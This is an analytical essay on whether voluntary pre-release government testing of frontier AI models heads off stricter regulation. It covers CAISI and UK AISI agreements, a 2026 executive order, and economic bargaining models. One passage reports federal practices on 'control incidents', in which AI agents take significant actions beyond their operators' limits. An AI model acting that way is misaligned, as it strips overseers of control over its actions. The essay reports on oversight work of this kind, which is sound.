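# Does voluntary government testing of frontier AI models forestall stricter regulation?

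## What voluntary testing involves and which rules it might forestall

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them let government staff test new models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. No law in the United States or the United Kingdom requires this. The companies take part under voluntary agreements, and the government testers have no legal power to stop a release.

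One explanation for the companies' willingness is that volunteering forestalls a compulsory rule, meaning that it makes the rule less likely, delays it or softens it. Some writers call this effect "preemption", but in United States law that word means federal law displacing state law. Whether volunteering forestalls a rule depends a good deal on what the testing involves and which compulsory rule would otherwise be adopted.

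### What a developer hands over

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which later documents abbreviate as "CAISSI."

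CAISI announced its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five.

NIST's announcement of that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest official account of what happens under the agreements. Developers give CAISI access to a model before its public release, and they frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Removing them lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, separately from how hard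 they are to bypass. Testing only the finished product would confuse the two, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may or may not be able to write one.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements cover assessment both before and after release, and NIST did not break the total down, so it is not a count of models tested before release. The announcement also left unclear whether developers hand over a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or let officials query the model on the company's machines.

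The announcement is vague about the dangers, with a general reference to national security. The Commerce Department was more specific when it renamed the body in June 2025, listing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For cyber risks, testers want to know whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. For biology and chemistry, they mostly want to know its "uplift", or how much further a person gets with the model than without it.

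A chemistry test from October 2026 gives some idea of the method. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a set of 600 questions called DualChem under a partnership with CAISI. Experts curated realistic questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the set. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the models answered about half of the questions accurately, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because a model trained on them would score well whatever its real ability. These are a company's figures for its own product, and a score on written questions is only loosely related to what a novice could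 do in a laboratory.

If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and the rest of the government. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets the model, postpone the launch or do nothing. NIST described the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements", and the announcement sets no threshold that a model must pass and grants no power to block one that falls short. Officials still benefit, because they learn about a hacking capability before criminals can use it and have time to repair their own systems.

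The British arrangement is similar. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and other dangers by agreement with their developers, and it also tests the models' safeguards. It is not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe or forbid their release. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from Head Topics, reports that CAISI, the American institute, has stopped publishing its assessments, has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, substantially less than UK AISI.

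### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second American channel for testing, run through the security agencies. Press accounts have often blurred the order's terms, so this description follows the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 contains all the provisions on assessing frontier models and on the government's early access to them. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with other officials, including the director of NIST. The text does not mention CAISI.

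The agencies' first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based only on their hacking ability. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order, and any government testing of it would have to happen under CAISI's agreements.

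The order does not publicly define a covered model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, assess the evaluation standards while the agencies keep the final decision.

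The other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it a developer would be able to do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

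The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when trusted partners get the model, which might be weeks before the public does. Many reports have instead described the provision as a review in the 30 days before public release. An earlier draft, which the White House postponed in May, allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

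Section 3(c) matters most to whether testing forestalls stricter rules. It provides that nothing in the section shall be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This gives developers some reassurance, because officials cannot use the order as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. But Congress could still legislate for licensing, and a president could sign a different order requiring it if a statute gave him the authority. The clause also covers only requirements to get permission to release a model. A duty to show the model to officials without needing their approval arguably falls outside it, and duties to publish information or report accidents plainly do.

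### What is public about the August framework

The agencies finished on time. Reuters reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that on 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the tests were final, without explaining what the government would measure or how it would report results. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration invited developers to discuss the tests but did not compel them.

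The framework itself remains secret, and the government has released little more than its title, date and length. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four federal bodies. A first batch of 132 pages arrived in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus posted samples of it in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), and nearly everything of substance in them was redacted. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, totalling 60 pages, but it had to list them. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026.

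Secrecy on this scale may not have been necessary. The June order applies the word "classified" to the measuring process, not to the framework. There are good reasons to hide test questions, but they do not extend to the terms on which companies take part. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* gave a broader justification, saying that the administration does not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

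According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), three anonymous sources told Axios that the review covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and exempts open-source models. The sources also said that models under review are kept in secure environments and that the company's own employees face limits on using them for the 30 days. The limits on employees, if real, go beyond anything in the order. Politico's sources said that the vetting would cover only top-tier American products. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that participants need not identify themselves and that nobody has to release results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted its model Astra.

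People disagree about what the framework is for. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody seriously expects the government to certify a model as safe, and that the tests are really useful for helping the government prepare early for coming models, for attack as well as defence. On that view, secrecy is natural. Protect Democracy worries that officials could use an unpublished process to influence which models are released and who gets them, and Marcus maintains that Trump is regulating AI while denouncing regulation. The text of the order favours the Semafor column's view, since it sets no penalty for staying out. A company might still feel that refusing was unwise, and outsiders can't check whether the seven-page framework gives it reason to.

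Because of this secrecy, a legislator who wonders whether voluntary testing has made a statute unnecessary cannot look up what the tests measure or how any model did on them. If she holds off on legislating, she does so because companies are taking part, without knowing whether the testing works.

### Stricter rules, from disclosure to licensing

"Stricter regulation" covers a wide range. The main candidates, from the least to the most intrusive, are these:

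1. Disclosure. A developer must publish or file information about its models, its safety tests or its plans for handling danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts.
2. Incident reporting. A developer must tell an authority when a model has caused harm or escaped control, or nearly has.
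3. Independent audit. An outside examiner must check whether the developer does what it claims to do.
4. Mandatory pre-release review. A developer must give the government access to a model before release. In the mildest version officials may look at the model but may not forbid it.
5. Power to halt. An authority may order a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.
6. Licensing. A developer may not release a model, or in some proposals even train it, without permission.

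A developer that needs a licence must wait until officials grant it, but if officials only have the power to halt a model, the developer can go ahead unless they use it. That is a large difference for a company racing its rivals, even if officials apply the same standard in both cases.

The ranking is by intrusiveness, which is not quite the same as burden. An audit that keeps examiners in the building all year may burden a company more than a month's review of one model. Details within a rule matter too. Mandatory review could have a limit of 14 days or 90, and a developer would fight hard for the shorter one.

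Incident reporting and audit already have voluntary federal counterparts. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies ask developers to share details of these incidents and of near misses with CAISI and the NSA, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

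Voluntary pre-deployment testing differs from mandatory review only in that developers are not obliged to take part. The same officials could run the same tests on the same models under a statute, so mandatory review is the rule that testing could most plausibly replace. It is harder to see how testing could substitute for a power to halt, because that power would let the government act on a bad result, which CAISI cannot do.

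Some of the least intrusive rules, however, already exist. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and these deal mainly with disclosure and incident reporting. Voluntary testing did not prevent these laws, but it might still forestall a federal equivalent or further state laws. A bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, which could relieve developers of a rule that voluntary testing had failed to forestall. Crediting the testing with that result would require evidence that it had persuaded Congress.

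### Two meanings of deterrence

Discussions of voluntary testing often refer to deterrence, a word that covers two different causal claims. The first is that the state deters firms from doing nothing, because they expect a compulsory rule if they don't volunteer. The second is that voluntary testing deters regulation, because officials or legislators see less need for a rule once firms have volunteered and so decide not to impose one that they could have imposed, which is called forbearance.

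Either claim can be true without the other. Developers might volunteer because they fear regulation and be regulated anyway. They might also volunteer for other reasons, such as free expert testing or good relations with a large customer, and legislators might still become less inclined to regulate. The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers could test whether the threat of regulation motivates firms by checking whether they sign up when a bill is advancing and lose interest when it fails. To show forbearance, researchers would have to compare what governments did after firms volunteered with what those governments would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe.

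The two claims also make each other harder to test. If firms volunteer mostly when regulation is close, volunteering and new rules will tend to occur together, and a careless observer will conclude that volunteering causes the rules, when it may even have delayed them. When no rule was ever likely, an observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a voluntary scheme with preventing one.

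Forbearance can also be partial. Volunteering might prevent a rule, delay it, or weaken it, for example by leading to a disclosure requirement instead of licensing. A developer can gain from any of these outcomes. Delay alone may be very valuable in an industry where a model is out of date within a year. But until a delayed rule arrives, an outside observer can't tell whether it has been delayed or prevented.

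There are three main positions on the effect of voluntary testing. The first is that volunteering is rational for developers because it forestalls stricter rules and burdens them less than those rules would. The second is that volunteering brings mandatory rules closer, because it gives the government the tests, staff and precedent that a statute would need. The third is that volunteering does forestall rules, and that this is bad because it leaves the public with weaker protection than the law would have given. The first and third can both be true, since a bargain that suits developers may be bad for everybody else. If the second is right about the overall effect, it undercuts the other two, which both assume that volunteering forestalls stricter rules.

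## The case that volunteering is rational because it forestalls rules

Developers who volunteer rarely claim to be heading off a law. They praised President Trump's June 2026 order on other grounds when he signed it. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, welcomed it because it would give defenders the AI tools they need, as Hürriyet Daily News reported. Anthropic spoke of American leadership in AI. According to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted safety frameworks to keep developing "through democratic institutions", which does not suggest that he wanted legislators to stay away.

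These statements are weak evidence either way. A company that volunteers in order to weaken the case for a law has good reason to keep quiet about it, because legislators who knew the motive would discount the offer. Its statements would therefore sound much like those of a company with no such motive.

Outsiders discuss this motive more openly. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the accord calms the worries behind calls for more AI regulation, though he doubts how long the commitments can last. Malhotra (2019), a professor at Stanford's business school, describes the general motive as reducing support for stricter rules among citizens, activists and politicians. In *The prospects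 for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes how an industry forestalls government rules by showing others, mainly legislators, that it can police itself.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reports that after the September meeting, President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said he believed they could monitor themselves without additional regulation. This is the response the argument predicts, but he had opposed AI regulation long before the companies signed anything, so his praise doesn't show that the accord changed his mind.

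### When joining pays

Suppose there is one developer and one government. A mandate, meaning any compulsory rule, would cost the developer M. Volunteering costs V, which covers staff time, perhaps a later launch, and the risk that officials find something embarrassing or leak something valuable. The developer thinks the chance of a mandate is p0 if it doesn't volunteer and p1 if it does. The part of M that the developer has already incurred by volunteering is r. For example, a developer that has built secure access for government testers won't have to build it again if a statute later requires it.

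If the developer stays out, it expects to pay p0·M. If it joins, it pays V for certain and then, with probability p1, whatever is left of the mandate, which is M − r. So joining is cheaper when

V + p1(M − r) < p0·M

which rearranges to

V < (p0 − p1)M + p1·r

Here (p0 − p1)M is what the developer saves by making the mandate less likely, and p1·r is what it saves if the mandate comes anyway.

Suppose M = 100, V = 10 and p0 = 0.4. Staying out then costs 40 on average. If r = 0, joining costs 10 + 100·p1 on average, so participation must cut the chance of a mandate to below 0.30 for joining to be cheaper. If r = 10, everything spent on volunteering counts towards later compliance. Joining then costs 10 + 90·p1, and the chance only has to fall below one third.

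If p0 = 0.05, no cut in the threat is large enough to justify joining, because the developer expects to lose only 5 by staying out and would have to spend 10 to remove that risk. More generally, forestalling can justify joining only if V is less than p0·M, which in this example means a threat above 10 per cent. The table gives the results for several levels of threat.

| Chance of a mandate if the developer stays out | Chance must fall below, if r = 0 | Chance must fall below, if r = 10 |
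|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | no cut is enough | no cut is enough |
| 0.05 | no cut is enough | no cut is enough |

Volunteering has to cut the chance of stricter rules by a larger proportion when that chance is lower to begin with. With r = 0, it has to cut the chance by a quarter if it starts at 0.40 and by half if it starts at 0.20.

If joining leaves the chance of a mandate at 0.40, the developer's only gain is an expected saving of 0.4·r, so r would have to exceed 25 to cover a cost of 10. In other words, if a mandate came, compliance would have to be cheaper by more than two and a half times what the developer spent on volunteering. That might happen if early participants got a statute written around the systems they already had, but it is a large saving to expect.

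The case is also weaker if the developer is trying to forestall mandatory pre-release review, the rule that testing could most plausibly replace, because that review might cost roughly as much as volunteering. If M is 10 as well and p0 is 0.4, the developer would spend 10 to save an expected 4, even if volunteering removed the threat completely. At that level of threat, a mandate has to cost more than two and a half times as much as volunteering before forestalling it can save the developer money.

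Licensing might easily cost that much, but voluntary testing is a poor substitute for it because testing gives officials no power to refuse a model. Licensing is also the rule developers have most reason to avoid. Voluntary testing is a good substitute for mandatory testing, which may not be worth avoiding. Defenders of the argument can reply that a statutory review would cost more than a voluntary one even if the tests were identical. It could bring fines, lawsuits and deadlines that officials can extend, and the developer could no longer withdraw. This seems right, but the argument then depends on how much those extras cost, and nobody has published an estimate.

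The condition covers only prevention, but volunteering can also be worthwhile if it softens or delays a rule. Suppose joining leaves the chance of a mandate at 0.40 but lowers its cost from 100 to 60. With r = 0, the developer then expects to pay 10 + 24 = 34, less than the 40 it would expect to pay without volunteering. Or suppose the original 100 consists of 20 a year over the next five years. A one-year delay saves the developer 8 on average, which is less than the 10 it spends on volunteering, but a two-year delay saves 16.

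Companies can also have reasons to join that are unrelated to regulation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003), a study of industrial pollution, distinguishes firms that volunteer to win customers or goodwill from firms that volunteer to avoid a costlier government policy. If such benefits, together with the free expert testing, exceed the costs of joining, V is negative and the developer should join even without a threat of regulation.

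Developers may also join because they fear officials. In an interview reported by CBN, Londoño worried that the June order gave the NSA director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. A company that joined to stay on good terms with the administration would be acting rationally, but it wouldn't be forestalling a rule. A developer's decision to join therefore doesn't show that it expected to forestall rules.

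### What the government can bargain for

The cost of volunteering, which the joining condition treats as fixed, depends on how much the government asks for, and the government has its own reasons to settle. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over how much the firm will clean up, and both know that a legislature may impose a rule if they fail to agree. The firm wants to avoid a harsher rule, and the regulator wants to avoid the delay and expense of a political fight.

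A companion paper, Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, gives the main result for a single firm. An agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much the firm cleans up under it depends on how likely legislation is.

A made-up example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose a mandate would give the public 100 units of protection and cost the developer 100. Under an agreement, the same protection would cost only 80, because the developer could choose its own methods. If the chance of a mandate without an agreement is 40 per cent, the developer's expected cost is 40. If an agreement would remove that chance, the developer will accept any agreement that costs less than 40, which allows for up to 50 units of protection.

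The government expects 40 units on average if the talks fail, and might accept 35 to avoid the fight. Any agreement between 35 and 50 units is better for both sides than what they expect without one.

Bargaining power determines where in that range they end up. If the developer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer just over 35 units, which is less protection than legislation would have given on average. If the government can make the offer, it can get nearly 50, which is more than that average. So the same threat can produce an agreement that is better or worse for the public than taking a chance on legislation.

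The size of the threat also moves the whole range. If the chance of a mandate is 20 per cent, the developer will accept at most 25 units and the government will settle for as little as 15. Segerson and Miceli found that a larger threat generally increases what the firm does under the agreement. If the threat is large enough, the firm may do as much as would be best for society.

The June order's 30-day limit looks like the result of such a negotiation. It is much closer to the 14 days that companies wanted than to the 90 in the draft, which might suggest that the companies had more bargaining power. But they weren't the only ones pushing for a lighter order. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president to warn that the measure would slow American companies in their race with China, according to press accounts cited by Hürriyet Daily News. If that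 call decided the limit, the president's own view of regulation explains the 30 days better than anything the companies offered.

### Offering citizens just enough

Segerson and Miceli take the probability of legislation as given. In a 2000 article, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett instead derived the threat of legislation from the behaviour of citizens who want a stricter rule. To get one, these citizens have to organise, which takes time and money. They must find each other, raise funds, learn the subject and lobby against an industry that is already organised.

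In their model, the firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether organising for a compulsory standard is still worth the cost. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard that reflects the pressure from each. If they don't, the government sets no standard and the firms do only what they chose to do voluntarily.

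Suppose that a successful campaign would win citizens a standard worth 50 to them, and that organising costs 15. If the firms do nothing, the citizens gain 35 by organising, so they organise. If the firms volunteer measures worth 35, they offer just enough to prevent a campaign, because it could add only 15 more, which would merely cover its cost.

Firms can therefore offer less when citizens find it harder to organise. If organising cost 30, measures worth 20 would be enough. If it cost more than 50, the firms would not need to offer anything, because no campaign would be worthwhile. If it cost nothing, citizens would accept no less than the full 50, and the firms would save only their own lobbying costs.

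Firms that volunteer keep citizens out of politics by giving them some of what they want, whereas a company in ordinary business competition keeps rivals out of its market by making entry unprofitable. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. A voluntary offer can save the resources both sides would otherwise spend on lobbying.

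They also found evidence that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less toxic waste. This supports the claim that firms respond to the threat, although members of conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, and might have influenced firms in those roles. The finding doesn't show that governments held off regulating as a result.

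How well the model fits AI depends on who would do the organising. The general public is mostly unorganised on AI, and a modest voluntary scheme might well persuade people that campaigning isn't worth their time. But some groups are already organised. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, has staff, money and a settled position. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the June order a step in the right direction but said voluntary frameworks "are not enough", because the government must be able to block dangerous releases. A group like this can run another campaign with relatively little extra effort, so developers would have to offer a good deal more to keep it quiet.

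### Penalties only for broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, make a case for volunteering that doesn't depend on forestalling a law. They compare a system that punishes every developer who takes risks with one that punishes only those who take risks after promising not to, and they find that the second works better. If they are right, a government could have good reason to prefer voluntary commitments even if it could easily legislate.

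In the model, two developers race for a prize over about 100 rounds, working either safely or unsafely in each. In the main example, safe work costs 1 per round and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at speed 1.5. The developers also share a market benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. An unsafe developer facing a safe one therefore earns 2.4 in the round, while the safe one earns 0.6 after costs. The prize is worth 10,000, and developers who finish together share it. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

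Whether the pair should cut corners depends on the risk of disaster. If both work unsafely, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only if no disaster happens. This is worth it when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which means the risk is below one third. In that range Han and colleagues want developers to take risks, and they call penalties that prevent this over-regulation. When the risk is above about 0.78, developers choose safety without any outside pressure. Between those two levels they face a dilemma, because the pair would do better if both were safe but each is drawn to cutting corners.

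A regulator who knew the risk could punish unsafe work in the middle range and leave it alone elsewhere. Han and colleagues think regulators often won't know the risk, particularly early in a technology's development, so they look for a rule that works without this knowledge.

They model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and they calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run. Developers can punish others by slowing them down. When every unsafe developer can be punished, and punishing slows the offender a lot but the punisher only a little, developers play safe across much of the low-risk range, where they ought to be taking risks. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, much unsafe work persists in the middle range.

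Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other, before the race, to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it. If one breaks it, the other can punish them. Developers who never promised go unpunished. When the risk is low, developers who openly take risks dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common developers are those who promise, keep their promises and punish those who break theirs. At higher risks, most developers work safely without promising anything. The results are similar in a second version, where an outside institution does the punishing.

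Some developers in the middle range promise to work safely even though there is no penalty for refusing. Refusing gives them no speed advantage, because developers who have promised work safely only with others who have promised, and cut corners when they meet a holdout. Two developers who keep their promises also do better than two who race unsafely, so others imitate them.

The result depends on strong assumptions. A disaster in the model ruins the developer that caused it and harms nobody else. If the calculation included harm to the public, the range in which risk-taking is desirable would shrink, and some of what Han and colleagues call over-regulation would be prudent. The race must also be short, with a final prize much larger than the earnings along the way. Only two developers race at a time, although Han and colleagues expect the same general results with more. Somebody also has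 to notice broken promises and punish them effectively. When punishment is inefficient, developers who promise safety and then cheat can survive in the population.

Today's voluntary AI schemes fit this model badly. CAISI's agreements are between a developer and the government, so no developer has agreed to be safe on condition that its rivals are. They are also agreements to allow testing, so a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The September accord is closer to a promise of safe conduct, but it imposes no penalties and names no federal agency to oversee compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Londoño suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive their customers, could enforce the commitments. If it did, the accord would have something like the sanction that Han and colleagues require,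 and companies that never signed would escape it, as they do in the model.

### What the argument needs

Forestalling rules is a good reason to volunteer only if the threat of a mandate is credible, the promise to hold off is believable, enough companies take part, and what they do satisfies voters or officials.

The threat has to be large enough for p0·M to exceed V. European regulators have made such threats openly. Dawson and Segerson cite voluntary agreements in the German energy sector that followed the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian agreements that followed the threat of a packaging tax. In a review of this literature, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) reports that some scholars believe voluntary schemes are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

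The White House has made no comparable threat about AI. On the day of the June order, it said it was not overseeing all new models and called such oversight "government overreach". If developers feared a mandate, they must have expected it from Congress, the states or a later president.

The promise has to be conditional as well as believable. If the government will hold off whatever companies do, they gain nothing by volunteering, and if it will regulate whatever they do, they gain only r. Economists usually model the promise with a clear target. In *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003), for example, farmers face a tax if voluntary measures miss an environmental goal set in advance. American AI policy has no public goal of this kind, so a developer can't know how much testing would be enough to forestall regulation.

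It is also unclear who could make such a promise, since the president can't bind Congress, the states or his successor. Even an official who made the promise sincerely might later be tempted to break it, because a mandate is easier to impose once developers have paid for secure access and shown officials how to test their models. But developers keep producing new models, and a government that broke its word over one could expect less help with the next, which reduces the temptation.

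The argument also holds only if enough companies take part, since officials are unlikely to drop a rule for a whole industry because one firm behaved well. Each company would prefer to leave volunteering to the others, and the bargain can fail for this reason even when all of them would gain from it. American participation is broad but uneven. Meta, for instance, signed the September accord but was not among the five companies that had agreements with CAISI in May.

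Finally, voluntary testing can forestall a mandate only if it satisfies the people who could bring one about, and so far their reactions differ. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has called for voluntary commitments, while Senator Elizabeth Warren described self-regulation as "a recipe for disaster" and other members of Congress have introduced bills for mandatory safeguards. These two reactions are weak evidence of whether the accord forestalls a mandate, because Johnson would probably have opposed one anyway and Warren still wants one. Forestalling depends on whether voluntary action sways undecided legislators and voters, and opinion experiments can provide more direct evidence of that than politicians' statements can.

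## The case that volunteering brings mandatory rules closer

Voluntary testing may make a mandate easier to enact, even when developers volunteer in order to avoid one. A legislature that wants to compel testing needs people who can run the tests, some idea of what compliance costs, and wording for the statute, and voluntary testing can supply all three. Developers that already comply may also support a rule, because they have less to lose from it than their rivals do and may even gain from it.

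### Staff and methods

Before 2023, governments had very few staff who could test a frontier model. CAISI now has such staff. They test models under voluntary agreements and could do the same work under a statute, so Congress wouldn't have to create an agency and wait for it to learn how.

A draft bill from June 2026 suggests how voluntary testing could lead to mandatory rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have established CAISI in law. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the bill authorised $100 million a year for three years, about ten times CAISI's present budget. CAISI, which relies on companies' cooperation, would still have written voluntary guidelines. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive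 Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI would also have overseen binding duties for the largest developers, including public safety plans and an outside audit every six months.

But expertise can also help a voluntary arrangement last, because legislators may see less need for mandatory rules if officials get good access and developers fix what the tests reveal. The sponsors also changed their minds about who should supervise. The bill they introduced in July gives the job to a new under secretary of commerce and to private examiners, and its official summary doesn't mention CAISI. Trained staff make mandatory testing feasible, but so far that hasn't been enough to get it adopted.

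### Early compliance as a signal

Officials often don't know what a rule would cost, and companies that dislike the rule have reason to exaggerate the cost. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) shows how one firm can reveal the cost by complying before it has to. In his model, the government would regulate if it knew that compliance was cheap, but it thinks compliance is probably expensive, so it doesn't. Two competing firms both know the true cost, and one is better at complying than the other.

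Officials have no reason to take the efficient firm's word that compliance is cheap. Even if compliance were expensive, the firm would gain from a rule because the rule would hurt its rival more. The firm can make its claim credible by adopting the cleaner technology early, which would be a sacrifice if compliance were expensive.

The table adapts one of Denicolò's numerical examples, with profits rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when neither complies.

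| Profit | If compliance is cheap | If compliance is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm, complying alone before any rule | 100 | 56 |
| Efficient firm, under a rule | 156 | 127 |
| Its rival, under a rule | 25 | 14 |

In this example, if compliance is cheap, complying early costs the efficient firm nothing, and the rule that follows raises its profit by 56. If compliance is expensive, the firm gives up 44 now to gain 27 later, which it won't do unless the later period matters at least 1.65 times as much as the first, perhaps because it lasts longer. When the later period matters less than that, early compliance reliably shows that compliance is cheap, so the government regulates. When it matters more, the firm sometimes complies early even though compliance is expensive, and the government may then impose a rule that costs society more than it is worth.

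Denicolò describes his conditions as restrictive. The efficient firm must gain from the rule even though its own costs rise, and it must care enough about future profits. The rule must be worthwhile only if compliance costs are low, and the government must initially expect those costs to be too high to justify regulating.

The last condition is doubtful for the present White House, which objects on principle to overseeing all new models, even if compliance is cheap. A state legislator who worries about driving companies away might be easier to persuade.

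CAISI's agreements also provide only part of the information officials would need. They show that five large developers can afford voluntary testing, which is useful evidence about the mildest form of mandatory pre-release review but little help in estimating the cost of a licence.

### Binding rivals

In *Environmental Regulation for Competitive Advantage* (1991), the economist Scott Barrett argued that a firm can profit from stricter regulation if its rivals find the rules harder to meet. Such a firm might want the government to respond to early compliance as it does in Denicolò's later model.

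Denicolò gives two examples. When California's air regulator tightened its petrol standards in the 1990s, the industry association fought the change, but Arco, the largest firm, supported it. Arco had already developed a cleaner petrol and had asked the regulator to base the standard on it. The chemical company DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), broke with other producers and lobbied for tighter limits on CFCs.

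A developer that would profit from a mandate has a reason to join a voluntary scheme to make the mandate more likely, rather than to prevent it. Suppose a mandate would be worth 20 to the developer because of the business its rivals would lose, and volunteering costs 5. If volunteering raises the chance of the mandate from 20 to 70 per cent, the developer gains 10 on average, which is more than the cost of volunteering.

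Denicolò points out that this theory and the theory that firms volunteer to forestall rules make different predictions. A firm trying to forestall a rule would most like it never to arrive, while a firm that is signalling may welcome the rule and lobby for it. A rule that follows volunteering doesn't show which theory is right, because the firm might have tried and failed to prevent it, or the rule might have been tougher if the firm hadn't volunteered.

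### Which voluntary practices became law

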